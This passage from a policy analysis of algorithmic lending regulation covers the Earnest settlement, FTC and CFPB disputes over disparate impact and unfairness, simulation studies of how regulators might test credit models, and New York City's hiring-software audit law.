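| No tests or other reasonable steps against fair-lending risk | Not alleged | Alleged |

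Pleading the same conduct under both federal and state law may have looked redundant in July 2025. A year later the CFPB's change to Regulation B took effect, and a lender in Earnest's position can now argue that using an input with a racially uneven effect does not breach the federal Act. The state would then have to rely on its own law to challenge the use of the college default rate. The claim about the letters would survive, because the duty to give accurate reasons has not changed.

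The claim about missing tests is the boldest of the five. Campbell's office alleged that skipping the tests was unfair or deceptive, partly because Earnest advertised its underwriting technology and customers reasonably expected a lender to use it lawfully. The office did not have to show that testing would have prevented any refusals. The FTC made a similar charge against Rite Aid, but it had thousands of recorded false matches as evidence. The Massachusetts announcement described models that "could lead to disparate harm" and gave no number of people harmed.

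This claim also depends on discrimination law more than it appears to. Earnest allegedly failed to reduce "fair lending risks", but an uneven effect is a legal risk only if some law forbids it. Without disparate impact liability, a lender could argue that it had much less to test for.

### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest paid the $2.5 million to the state. The attorney general may use the money for payments to consumers but does not have to, so applicants whom Earnest refused have no assurance of getting anything. The rest of the agreement is mostly about process. Earnest must:

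- create an algorithmic oversight team with a named chair, and let any employee report suspected bias to it without reprisal;
- test its underwriting models and knockout rules for fair-lending problems every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint;
- keep an inventory of its models, including their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results;
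- record each applicant's data, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision and price, and whether an accepted borrower later defaulted;
- adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models, and be able to check every reason in every refusal letter.

The duty to use interpretable models goes beyond federal law, which requires only that a lender give accurate reasons. Earnest must also have a model risk management policy. This requirement resembles the guidance for banks, which never covered nonbank lenders like Earnest, but it is meant to prevent harm to applicants instead of losses to the lender.

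A few terms concern design. Earnest may not use the college default rate or college rank in any model, apply the green-card rule, build a model that replicates it, or ask applicants for access to their social media accounts. Campbell's office had not alleged that college rank was discriminatory, and its allegations did not mention social media. An inspector can check for a banned input by reading the list of inputs, which is much easier than measuring an effect. But a complex model may be able to infer a college's default rate from other data, such as the size of the applicant's debt and her type of degree, so the yearly tests are needed to back up the ban.

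Earnest must track defaults among the people it lends to, but nothing requires it to find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The tests therefore can't show whether a refusal was wrong. They can reveal a gap between groups, but the agreement does not set a maximum gap.

Earnest had up to 330 days to review its compliance, correct any problems and report to the attorney general, with three more annual reports to follow. The first report was therefore due by about June 2026, a month before the federal effects test was removed from Regulation B. Earnest's duty to test continues after that change because it comes from the agreement.

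### The Passport case

The FTC had tried a similar theory three years earlier. In an October 2022 settlement, Passport Automotive Group, a chain of car dealerships, agreed to pay $3.38 million and adopt a fair-lending programme with strict limits on interest markups, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Settles with Auto Dealer* (2022). Passport added two percentage points to the interest rate on loans it arranged. Employees could reduce or waive the markup if a customer had a competing offer or a cap on monthly payments, and were supposed to document why, but Passport did not enforce this. Over the three years to August 2020, Black customers paid on average $291 more in interest than similar white customers, and Latino customers paid $235 more.

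The FTC charged this both as credit discrimination and as an unfair practice under section 5 of the FTC Act, the first time it had alleged that a disparate impact was unfair. The vote was 4–1, according to Kelley Drye's *Update on Discrimination and Unfairness*. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, Phillips (2022) supported the credit discrimination charge but objected to the unfairness charge.

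He argued mainly from the text of Section 5. When Congress bans discrimination, he wrote, it uses the word, names the protected groups and specifies a field such as housing, employment or credit. Section 5 does none of this, so if it covered discrimination, nothing would stop the FTC from pursuing a music service whose algorithm recommends more male artists than female ones. He thought that people who want to use unfairness to fill gaps in discrimination law forget that Congress chose the limits of those laws.

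The music example is weaker than it sounds, because the FTC would have to prove a substantial injury, and a listener who hears fewer women has probably not suffered one, whereas Passport's customers lost money. Phillips also argued that section 5 fails the Supreme Court's test for disparate impact, which requires a discrimination law's text to refer to the consequences of actions and not just to motives. But the statute defines unfairness entirely by consequences. A much better argument is that section 5 doesn't list protected groups.

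Phillips also objected that the FTC misapplied the test by treating the disparity, rather than the markup policy, as the conduct. It therefore considered only the disparity when it weighed costs and benefits. If it had weighed the whole policy, it would have had to count the savings of customers who negotiated a lower rate. The same problem arose in the Rite Aid case, where the FTC described the conduct as a failure to take precautions, which left almost no benefits to weigh.

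He also called the unfairness charge redundant because the credit discrimination charge already covered the conduct. That was true in 2022, when he knew of no court that had rejected disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB now rejects it, so the unfairness charge would no longer be redundant. But his point about gaps would also be stronger, because if the CFPB is right that Congress did not authorise disparate impact claims in credit, an agency that brought them as unfairness claims would be overriding Congress.

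### The Texas ruling and the end of the effects test

The CFPB went further than the FTC in March 2022, when it changed its examination manual to treat discrimination as unfair across consumer finance, including products such as bank accounts that credit law does not cover. According to the *Opinion and Order* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, examiners had to check whether a company evaluated its decision-making processes for discrimination before using them and monitored them afterwards, and they could obtain its algorithms and customer demographics. Every supervised firm would have faced something like the testing duties that Earnest later accepted.

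The US Chamber of Commerce and several banking associations sued, and Judge J. Campbell Barker ruled for them in September 2023. He held that the CFPB's funding was unconstitutional and that the change exceeded the agency's power over unfair practices, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *As Predicted, Texas Federal Court Holds CFPB Overstepped Its Authority* (2023) reports. The Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding in another case in 2024, so only the second ground still matters. Barker reasoned that the Dodd-Frank Act treats discrimination and unfairness as distinct, according to Insurance Journal (2023). He also applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance.

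Public Citizen's *Chamber of Commerce's Forum Shopping Pays Off in Discrimination/Unfairness Case* disputes both arguments. It points out that Dodd-Frank also lists "unfair" and "deceptive" separately, yet lawyers often treat deception as a kind of unfairness, so listing two concepts separately does not prove that they cannot overlap. It also argues that the major questions doctrine concerns powers an agency has newly discovered in an old law, whereas federal agencies had used unfairness against discrimination for decades, for example in a 1978 airline case. The point about overlap is persuasive. The history gives less support for using disparate impact because, as Public Citizen notes, the CFPB's staff had said they did not use that test to decide what was unfair. A court could accept that deliberate discrimination is unfair and still reject the claim about Earnest's college input, which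 did not depend on intent.

No appeals court has settled either point. The CFPB appealed, but under new leadership it agreed to end the case, and the Fifth Circuit dismissed it on 1 May 2025. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Agrees to Dismiss CFPB's UDAAP Examination Manual Appeal* (2025) links this to a Bureau memo that prioritized proven intentional discrimination over cases based solely on statistics. But the administration has not given up the broader idea. President Trump's August 2025 order against "debanking", the refusal of bank services over a customer's politics, religion or lawful business, relies on both section 5 and Dodd-Frank. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Is There Legal Authority for Trump's Debanking Executive Order* (2025) points out that Barker's logic undermines the order too.

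The CFPB then turned to credit law, proposing in November 2025 to remove the effects test from Regulation B. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, according to HousingWire, but the final rule of April 2026 barely differed from it. The Bureau now considers its earlier position "not the best interpretation" of the Act, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*. The ban on intentionally treating people differently remains. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

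The first lawsuit against the rule, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), was filed in May. Two of its four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders detect bias in their models. Disparate impact was an outcome rule, but it created a market for testing because lenders could be liable for their models' results. Without that liability, many will have less reason to pay for tests.

### Two tests on the same models

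To see whether unfairness could serve the same purpose, Gillis and colleagues tried both tests on the same prediction models. They used three public datasets: 1994 US census records, to predict whether someone earned over $50,000; German credit records, to predict who was a good risk; and Boston-area mortgage applications, to predict approval. For each dataset they trained models of five common types, some with software that reduces disparities, and discarded the least accurate, which left between 250 and 464 candidates. They then picked one model as the lender's choice and asked whether it would fail each test, and which of the others would be an acceptable replacement. They measured disparity as the difference in approval rates between men and women in the German data and between white and non-white people in the other two.

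They matched the tests element by element.

| Element | Disparate impact | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that starts a case | A disparity large enough to matter in practice | Substantial injury |
| Justification | A business need for the practice | Consumers could reasonably have avoided the harm |
| Weighing | No less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need | Benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury |

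The German data illustrate the first row. Gillis and colleagues assumed that a 10-point gap in approval rates between men and women was enough for disparate impact, and that substantial injury required 15 points. The gap from the lender's model fell between the two, so it triggered the disparate impact test but not the unfairness test. They chose both thresholds for illustration, and no court or agency has adopted either. If they had assumed 10 points for both, the two tests would have given the same result. They also suggest that a model could trigger only the unfairness test, since a gap too small to matter in practice under disparate impact might still seriously injure a few people.

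The second row is the loosest match, because a business need is the lender's reason for acting, while avoidability concerns what the customer could have done. Scholars and regulators have suggested that nobody can reasonably avoid discrimination, because people cannot change their race. Earnest's applicants might also have found it hard to avoid an input that its letters did not mention. Gillis and colleagues left this element out of their simulation.

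The two tests differ most in how they weigh alternatives. In one version of disparate impact, a fairer model counts as an alternative only if it is at most a point or two less accurate than the lender's model. Gillis and colleagues interpreted unfairness as a trade-off, in which a fairer model is preferable if it reduces the gap enough for each point of accuracy lost. The required reduction ranges from one point in the most lenient version to four in the strictest. In the German data, some models nearly eliminated the gap but lost 4.5 points of accuracy, so they would fail the disparate impact limits and pass the more lenient versions of the unfairness test. In the census data, one model stayed within a point of the lender's accuracy but cut the gap by only 0.75 points, so it passed the looser disparate impact limits and failed every version of the unfairness test.

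Suppose the lender with 10,000 applicants has fixed its fault over irregular pay and now refuses 26 per cent of the ethnic minority and 14.75 per cent of everyone else, a gap of 11.25 points. Another model would cut the gap by 8 points but make 300 more mistakes, a 3-point loss of accuracy. If an alternative could lose at most 2 points of accuracy, a disparate impact plaintiff could not rely on this model, and the lender would win. Under an unfairness test that requires the gap to fall by two points for each point of accuracy lost, a cut of 6 points would be enough, so the lender would lose. Phillips had warned that a practice permitted by discrimination law could be condemned as unfair in this way. If the test required four points instead of two, the gap would have to fall by 12 points, and the lender would win.

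The simulation shows that the two tests can disagree, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would, because the results depend on thresholds that nobody has settled. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of a lender's benefit in the mortgage data, where a model scored well by matching past approvals, not by predicting repayment. Earnest's model for new loans had the same flaw.

### A wrong model and an uneven one

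An unfairness claim works best when the model is wrong. In the example of irregular pay, 300 people lost $120,000 in total because of a fault that benefited nobody. An attorney general could bring the claim without mentioning race, and could also act for the 120 victims who do not belong to the minority, whom a disparate impact case might not help directly.

An input like the college default rate is harder, because it may predict defaults correctly on average. Suppose a lender uses it to charge 1,000 graduates of high-default colleges $200 more and 1,000 graduates of low-default colleges $200 less. The injury and the benefit are each $200,000, whoever the borrowers are. If 400 people in the first group and 100 in the second are Black, a disparate impact plaintiff could start a case with those figures, and could win by showing that applicants' own payment records predict default almost as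 well. In an unfairness case, the injury and benefit would still be equal unless the court counted the racial gap as a separate injury. Gillis and colleagues assumed that it would when they weighed the gap against accuracy, but Phillips and Barker disagreed with the agencies on this point.

So unfairness can replace disparate impact for faulty models, but applying it to accurate models with uneven effects requires the idea of a protected group from discrimination law. Campbell's office openly relied on that idea when it alleged that the college input discriminated by race and was therefore unfair. A state with its own discrimination law can defend that step more easily than the FTC can, because its legislature has already named the protected groups.

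Even so, state laws are uneven. Gillis and colleagues report that twenty-one states exempt insurance companies from their bans on unfair practices, three times the number that exempt most lenders, so a pricing model with Earnest's faults might escape the ban in one industry but not in another. The Massachusetts law, Chapter 93A, has a different weakness. It directs state courts to be guided by how the FTC and the federal courts interpret section 5, and in August 2026 the FTC stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. That decision does not bind Massachusetts judges, but lenders can now cite it in their defense, which Earnest could not do.

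## A simulated regulator and lender: which rule works best on credit data

Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts requires it to keep its models interpretable. A regulator can read a simple model, but such a model may predict repayment less well, so the lender turns away more applicants who would repay and accepts more who won't. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, weighed these effects against each other, first in a mathematical model and then on American credit records. They let a simulated lender choose its preferred scoring model under several rules, then measured how accurate each model was and how unevenly it treated minority applicants. They tested every rule on the same borrowers, a comparison that enforcement cases don't offer.

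### What the regulator can see

Write *x* for an applicant's credit record and *y* for what she does, with *y* = 1 if she repays and *y* = 0 if she defaults. The lender chooses a function *f* that turns the record into a predicted chance of repayment, *f*(*x*). It wants accurate predictions, so it minimises

average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))²

The regulator wants accuracy too, but she has another aim. In the main version she dislikes a gap between the scores of the majority and those of a minority, and minimises

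average of (*y* − *f*(*x*))² + *λ* × (majority's average score − minority's average score)

The number *λ* expresses how much accuracy she would give up to narrow the gap.

The regulator cannot read the lender's model, *f*, because it has too many parts or the lender keeps it secret, so she sees only a summary. An analyst produces the summary with an ordinary linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of a few inputs that comes closest to the model's predictions for many applicants. The summary consists of those weights. SHAP calculates its weights differently but also reduces a complex model to a few numbers.

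The regulator announces the weights she wants, and the lender may then use any model whose summary matches them. Its best choice is

*f*(*x*) = *β* · *x*ₛ + *r*(*x*)

Here *x*ₛ stands for the few inputs in the summary, *β* for the regulator's weights, and *r*(*x*) for the part of the lender's preferred model that the summary leaves out. The lender uses exactly the regulator's weights on the inputs in the summary and leaves *r*(*x*) unchanged.

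The regulator can instead allow only simple models, meaning weighted sums of a few inputs. The summary is then the whole model, which she in effect writes herself.

### When simple models are the better rule

Write *L*(*x*) for the lender's ideal prediction and *R*(*x*) for the regulator's. Blattner and colleagues prove that she does better by allowing only simple models when

smallest average of (*R*(*x*) − *b* · *x*ₛ)² < smallest average of (*L*(*x*) − *R*(*x*) − *b* · *x*ₛ)²

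where *b* can be any set of weights, and the inputs *x*ₛ need not be the same on both sides. The left side measures how badly a simple model imitates what the regulator wants. The right side measures how much of her disagreement with the lender escapes the summary.

Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment and, independently, a fifth have irregular pay. The lender's best prediction of repayment is 90 per cent, minus 20 points for a missed payment and 16 for irregular pay. Many irregular earners belong to a minority, so the regulator would rather take off only 6 points for irregular pay. She would lower everyone's starting point to 88 to keep the average score the same, but she can handle only one input.

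| Applicant | Share | Lender's ideal | Regulator's ideal | Simple model using missed payments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, regular pay | 40% | 90 | 88 | 86.8 |
| No missed payment, irregular pay | 10% | 74 | 82 | 86.8 |
| Missed payment, regular pay | 40% | 70 | 68 | 66.8 |
| Missed payment, irregular pay | 10% | 54 | 62 | 66.8 |

A general-purpose summary would report the weight on missed payments, because they account for most of the variation in the lender's predictions. But the regulator and the lender already agree on that weight, so a rule about it changes nothing, and the lender's model stays an average of 16 squared points away from the regulator's ideal. The simple model is only 5.8 away, so the regulator would rather ban complex models. If the summary reported the weight on irregular pay instead, she could set that weight to 6 and get exactly the model she wants.

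Now suppose the regulator wanted irregular pay to lower a score by 14 points, close to the lender's 16. The general-purpose summary would leave a distance of only 0.6, while the simple model, which ignores irregular pay, would leave a distance of 31. Banning complex models makes sense only if the disagreement between regulator and lender is large and hard to summarise, or if a simple model loses little.

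The regulator and lender may also agree about every applicant but give different weight to different types, as when the regulator worries more about seasonal workers. A flexible model can give each type its own best prediction, so the lender's preferred model also suits the regulator. A simple model has to compromise between types, and the two sides prefer different compromises.

### What a fair-minded regulator should look at

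Blattner and colleagues also work out the ideal model of a regulator who dislikes the gap between groups:

*R*(*x*) = *L*(*x*) − *λ* / (2*m*(1 − *m*)) × (*m*(*x*) − *m*)

Here *m* is the majority's share of all applicants, and *m*(*x*) is the chance that someone with record *x* belongs to the majority. If *m* = 0.8 and *λ* = 0.05, the regulator would add 4.7 points to the score of an applicant whose record implies a 50 per cent chance of belonging to the majority, and subtract 1.6 points if the chance is 90 per cent.

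The adjustment depends only on what the record reveals about the applicant's group. The regulator's best summary therefore uses the inputs that best predict group, even if other inputs predict repayment much better. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer. If the regulator could see each applicant's group directly, she could regulate the average score of each group instead.

### The credit card test

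Blattner and colleagues used the credit bureau files of about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012, taking 80 per cent of them to build models and the rest to test them. Each file had 518 inputs, such as past defaults, debts and credit limits, and the models predicted whether the borrower would default within 24 months. The complex models were boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The simple models were weighted sums of five inputs. Race was not an input, but the researchers estimated it from names and addresses, and classed about 20 per cent of borrowers as minority. The simulated lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 per cent.

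Both summaries also had five inputs. The general-purpose one used the five that best predict repayment, and the targeted one used the five that best predict minority status. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported errors.

| Rule | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Average squared error | Variation in repayment explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
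| No rule | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 | 28% |
| General-purpose summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 | 21% |
| Targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 | 21% |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 | 15% |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 | 12% |

A gap of 4.5 percentage points means about 90 more refusals among 2,000 minority applicants than there would be at the majority's approval rate. The general-purpose summary cuts this to about 17 and the targeted one to about 1.

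The paper's introduction understates how much simple models narrow the gap in approvals. It gives the reduction as only 1.0 percentage point, but in the results 1.0 point is the gap that remains. The regulator's simple model is almost as even-handed in its approvals as the complex model under the general-purpose summary, so the argument against simple models is mostly about accuracy.

The targeted rule reduces the approval gap to zero at one cut-off, but the two groups' average scores still differ by 4 points. A lender that used those scores to set interest rates would still charge minority borrowers more on average.

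### Why the targeted summary wins

The general-purpose summary consists mainly of signs of past trouble, such as the share of a borrower's accounts that were ever overdue. These inputs predict default well, but some are only weakly related to the difference between groups. For example, the number of accounts ever at least 60 days overdue has a correlation of 0.33 with default but only 0.12 with minority status.

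The targeted summary leans towards measures of access to credit, including the average limit on a borrower's cards and whether she is a "transactor", roughly someone who pays off her balance instead of borrowing on it. The average card limit is a weaker predictor of default (correlation −0.20), but it is correlated nearly as strongly with minority status (−0.18). People whom banks have historically excluded tend to have low limits, whether or not they are bad risks.

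The lender's preferred model predicts less default for people with high credit limits. In the targeted summary, its weight on the average limit is −0.040. The regulator moves this weight to +0.008, so high limits no longer lower predicted default, and cuts the weight on transactor behaviour by about four fifths. These changes narrow the gap with little loss in performance, because the model can still use all its information about missed payments.

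### How much accuracy the complex model keeps

The targeted rule lowers the share of variation that the model explains from 28 to 21 per cent, a loss of about a quarter, though Blattner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. They also tested a model whose only input was a commercially available credit score, and its error was 0.1031, the same as that of the regulated complex model. A lender that followed the targeted rule would therefore predict no better than one that bought a standard score, although its approvals would be much more even than those of its own unregulated model.

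Another benchmark complicates the case against simple models. A weighted sum of all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934. So most of the accuracy a simple model loses comes from using only five inputs, and very little from giving up the trees. The ranking of the rules stayed the same when the researchers allowed ten or twenty inputs, but a much longer weighted sum might keep most of the accuracy with every weight still visible.

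Reading those weights could still mislead an inspector. In one of the paper's regressions, one input records whether a borrower's file lacks the balance of a recent premium card, and another records whether it lacks the card's credit limit. Their weights are +9.50 and −9.49. Each weight looks very large alone, but the two nearly cancel out because the inputs carry almost the same information.

### A regulator who fears a recession

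In another version of the test, the regulator worried about losses in a downturn instead of the gap between groups. The researchers added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card, and assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and none in a good one. The lender gave the bad economy a weight of 20 per cent, while the regulator considered only the bad economy.

With no rule, the complex model's error in the bad economy was 0.178, slightly worse than the 0.175 of the regulator's own simple model. The general-purpose summary cut the error to 0.156, and the targeted one cut it to almost exactly the same level. Targeting helped so little because both summaries relied on signs of past credit trouble, which also identify the people most exposed to a recession.

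The lender would welcome the targeted rule only if the alternative were a simple model that the regulator dictated. With the two economies weighted as the lender weights them, its average error is 0.131 under the targeted rule, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model, and 0.123 with a simple model it chose itself. The rule also barely affected who got a card. When the lender was free to choose, it approved 65 per cent of the people who would default in a bad economy, compared with 63 per cent under the targeted rule.

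### Before training, before use, after use

Blattner's regulator intervenes at one point, after the lender finishes a model but before the lender uses it. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, ask whether this is the best time to intervene. They distinguish rule timing, the stage that a rule targets, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which somebody checks compliance. The check can come later than the stage the rule targets but not earlier.

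| The rule targets | Check before training | Check before use | Check after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data and design, before training | A lender gets a licence only if it will leave race out of its data | The lender documents before launch that it left race out | After complaints, an investigator looks for race in the data |
| The finished model | Impossible | The regulator examines a summary of the model before launch | After a gap in refusals appears, the regulator asks whether the model was justified |
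| The results | Impossible | Impossible | The regulator compares actual refusal rates |

Several of the American cases fit this table. The ban on Earnest's use of college default rates applies to the stage before training. Disparate impact law usually starts with results, but the lender's business justification concerns the finished model, so Gillis and colleagues describe this law as a late check on an earlier stage. Similarly, the FTC did not examine Rite Aid's failure to test until shoppers had complained.

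They argue that algorithms offer a special opportunity to regulate the finished model. Earnest's underwriters consulted a five-page list of factors, but nobody could have tested the list in advance because it did not determine their decisions. A trained model fixes every decision in advance, so a regulator can run it on past applicants and see whom it would refuse. Car safety regulation already works roughly this way. American regulators set standards that a new car model must meet before production and can order recalls once people are driving it.

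### Three models and an uncertain economy

Gillis and colleagues illustrate the choice between stages with a lender that picks one of three models. The risky one lends to many people, the conservative one lends only to very safe borrowers, and the imprecise one makes needless mistakes. The payoffs depend on whether the economy does well or badly.

| Model | Lender's profit, good economy | Lender's profit, bad economy | Regulator's score, good economy | Regulator's score, bad economy |
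|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lender sees its training data before it chooses. There is a 75% chance that the data are promising, in which case the economy has a two-thirds chance of turning out well. Otherwise the data are worrying, and the economy is certain to be bad.

If the data are promising, the risky model gives the regulator an average of ⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 1 = 3, compared with 2 for the conservative model, so the regulator prefers the risky model, as does the lender. If the data are worrying, the regulator prefers the conservative model, but the lender still makes more from the risky one. With no rule, the lender therefore always chooses the risky model. Its average profit is 4, and the regulator's average score is ¾ × 3 − ¼ × 1 = 2. A rule that kept the lender from using the signal in its data would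 not help, because the lender would choose the risky model anyway.

Suppose the regulator can take away more than the lender's profit, leaving it with −6, whenever loans turn out badly. With promising data, the risky model would now earn the lender ⅔ × 6 − ⅓ × 6 = 2 on average, and the conservative one would earn 3. The lender therefore always chooses the conservative model, which prevents reckless lending but also the lending that the regulator wanted. The regulator's score is still 2, and the lender's profit has dropped to 2.5.

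The regulator can instead test the finished model. Before the lender uses it, she pays a cost *c* to look at the training data, and allows the risky model only if the data are promising. Her average score rises to ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 2 = 2.75, minus *c*. She could also wait, and test only if the lender uses the risky model and the economy turns out bad. The lender knows this test would expose misuse, so it still uses the risky model only when the data are promising. The regulator then pays only when promising data are followed by a bad economy, which happens a quarter of the time, so her average cost is *c*/4.

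| Rule | Lender's choice | Lender's average profit | Regulator's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | 4 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty for bad results | Always conservative | 2.5 | 2 |
| Test before use | Risky only if the data are promising | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c* |
| Test only after bad results | Risky only if the data are promising | 3.75 | 2.75 − *c*/4 |

Testing is worthwhile before use if *c* is below 0.75, and after bad results if *c* is below 3.

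### Bad luck and bad conduct

The heavy penalty fails because a bad result is weak evidence of what the lender did. With no rule, the economy turns out bad in half the cases where the lender uses the risky model. In half of those cases, the lender had ignored worrying data. In the rest, its data were promising and it chose the model the regulator herself would have chosen. A regulator who sees only the defaults punishes the lender either way. The lender responds by refusing borderline applicants, so a penalty meant to protect borrowers can leave more of them without credit. If the regulator also examines the training data, she can avoid punishing a lender whose data were promising.

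A lighter penalty would do much better in this example. If the lender's profit fell to 0 after a bad result, it would average 4 from the risky model and 3 from the conservative one when the data were promising. When the data were worrying, it would average 0 from the risky model and 1 from the conservative one. The regulator would score 2.75 without testing anything. Any penalty that leaves the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 has this effect. The example is a weaker argument against judging results than the main comparison suggests, because it depends on a badly chosen penalty.

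But the regulator has to know the payoffs to find that range, and the penalty needed may exceed the lender's profit. Suppose the data were worrying but the economy still had a 40 per cent chance of doing well. If the lender could not lose more than its profit, it would average 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from the risky model and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 from the conservative one. It would choose the risky model, although the regulator would still prefer the conservative one. Only a penalty larger than its profit would deter it, and a firm with few assets may be unable to pay one.

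Gillis and colleagues conclude that checking results alone may be enough when the training data closely resemble the conditions in which the model will be used and penalties work well. Otherwise, they favour using the results to decide which lenders to investigate, and examining the finished model to decide which were at fault.

Waiting for bad results before testing saves money only if the regulator can see those results. In the example, the bad results are defaults, which appear in the lender's accounts within months. The 300 wrongly refused applicants would never trigger a test, so the regulator has to check for that kind of fault before the lender uses the system, or on a fixed schedule. She also has to keep her promise to investigate when results are bad. If the threat works, every test finds a lender that did nothing wrong, and a legislature looking for savings may ask why it pays for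 the tests.

### Knowing what to look for

Both papers assume the regulator knows a great deal. In the credit card test, she knows the data as well as the lender does and knows how its aims differ from hers. She needs this knowledge because a summary focused on the wrong inputs can be useless, as the example of missed payments and irregular pay showed. In the three-model example, a summary that distinguished the imprecise model from the other two, but not the risky model from the conservative one, would also be useless to her.

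The theory also deals with disagreement between lender and regulator rather than error. The lender in Blattner's model predicts as accurately as it can, and the regulator objects only because it also cares about other things. The lender that misread irregular pay made a mistake, and correcting its model would have served both sides. A summary that included missing pay deposits would have shown their large weight, but not that the weight was a mistake. The credit card data also can't show whether refusals were mistakes, because everyone in them got a card. In the recession test, the researchers had to assume what would have happened with the refused applicants.

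The regulator also needs legal power to pursue her aim. By removing the effects test from Regulation B, the CFPB has effectively set *λ* to zero for credit. A state such as New Jersey could still use the targeted summary. But that method adjusts weights according to how well inputs predict race, so lenders there could cite it as another example of the race-conscious choices they object to.

In 2019, Gillis and Spiess proposed a different kind of test, for which the regulator needs to know less in advance about which inputs matter. As *Regulating Algorithms* describes it, the regulator runs the finished model on applicants she has chosen and studies the decisions, much as bank supervisors test a bank against a hypothetical crisis. The test works like the imaginary loan files suggested earlier for comparing banks. The regulator can include seasonal workers without knowing how the model treats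 a missing deposit, but she has to think of including them.

### How lenders might respond

The simulated lender matches the regulator's weights and otherwise predicts as accurately as it can, without trying to defeat the rule. A real lender could leave the approved model alone and change other steps in its lending process. For instance, Earnest's knockout rules ended some applications before any model scored them. A regulator who tested only the scoring model would approve it, and the gap in refusals would remain.

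The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes how people who can see the criteria used to judge them work to satisfy those criteria instead of the purpose behind them. The essay is about people whom algorithms score, but lenders facing a published test have the same incentive, as the German banks did when their own estimates determined their capital requirements. Keeping the targeted rule secret would not help much, because a lender cannot match weights it does not know. The regulator could keep some additional checks secret, such as the list of test applicants.

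The summary is harder to fool with a model that behaves well only on artificial cases, because Blattner's regression uses the model's predictions for real applicants. The lender would have to disguise how it treats the people it wants to sort. The summary also partly detects stand-ins. If the lender replaced the average card limit with another input that rises and falls with it, the new input's effect would show up in the weight on the limit.

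How lenders would respond is an empirical question, and fair lending law offers decades of experience. Drawing on that experience, *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) warns that regulators struggle to foresee how firms will react and what practical problems firms will have in complying. It also suggests that researchers have overlooked this experience because fair lending supervision is deliberately confidential. Confidentiality may make the tests harder to game, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to learn which ones work.

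### What testing costs

The cost *c* covers staff who can rebuild a lender's training data and run its model, and the lender's time in helping them. This cost recurs because a model's performance can change. *Regulating Machine Learning* (Coglianese, 2023) notes that the same algorithm can perform quite differently over time as it takes in new data. In the three-model example, a regulator who had to run the test four times to keep one approval valid could spend only about 0.19 on each test, a quarter of 0.75. Coglianese suggests that regulators use machine learning themselves, which might lower the cost.

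Testing may also fall short even when it is affordable. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model algorithms whose harm to outsiders is very uncertain, and find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to reach the best outcome for society. This result is at odds with the most optimistic case in Gillis and colleagues' argument, in which free tests that reveal everything let the regulator pick the model herself. The difference matters most for new systems, whose harms a test may not reveal before people start using them.

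Credit records also suit this method unusually well. Every applicant has the same 518 columns, the model does one job, and a default is easy to recognise, so a regression on five inputs can capture much of what the regulator needs. A language model that reads an applicant's letter of explanation has no fixed list of inputs to choose from. The regulator could still give it test letters that differ in a single detail, such as whether the applicant has a seasonal contract, and compare its answers.

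## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) protects both consumers and job applicants, though applicants are not consumers in the usual sense. It enforces Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission a yearly audit of how their hiring software treats different groups and to publish the figures. The law regulates process but produces evidence about outcomes. Because employers must post the figures on their websites, outsiders can check whether they comply, which they cannot do with a bank's confidential validation reports.

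### What employers must do

The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score or classify candidates and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, explains that an employer using such a tool to fill a New York office job has three main duties:

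- An independent auditor must check the tool every year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but the city does not approve or license auditors.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results, including the number of applicants and the figures for each group.
- The employer must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough.

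### Calculating an impact ratio

The main measure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool screens 1,000 applicants and passes 458 to a recruiter, its overall selection rate is 45.8%.

| Group | Applicants | Passed on | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 250 | 120 | 48% | 0.96 |
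| Hispanic | 160 | 72 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black | 180 | 63 | 35% | 0.70 |
| Native American | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.60 |

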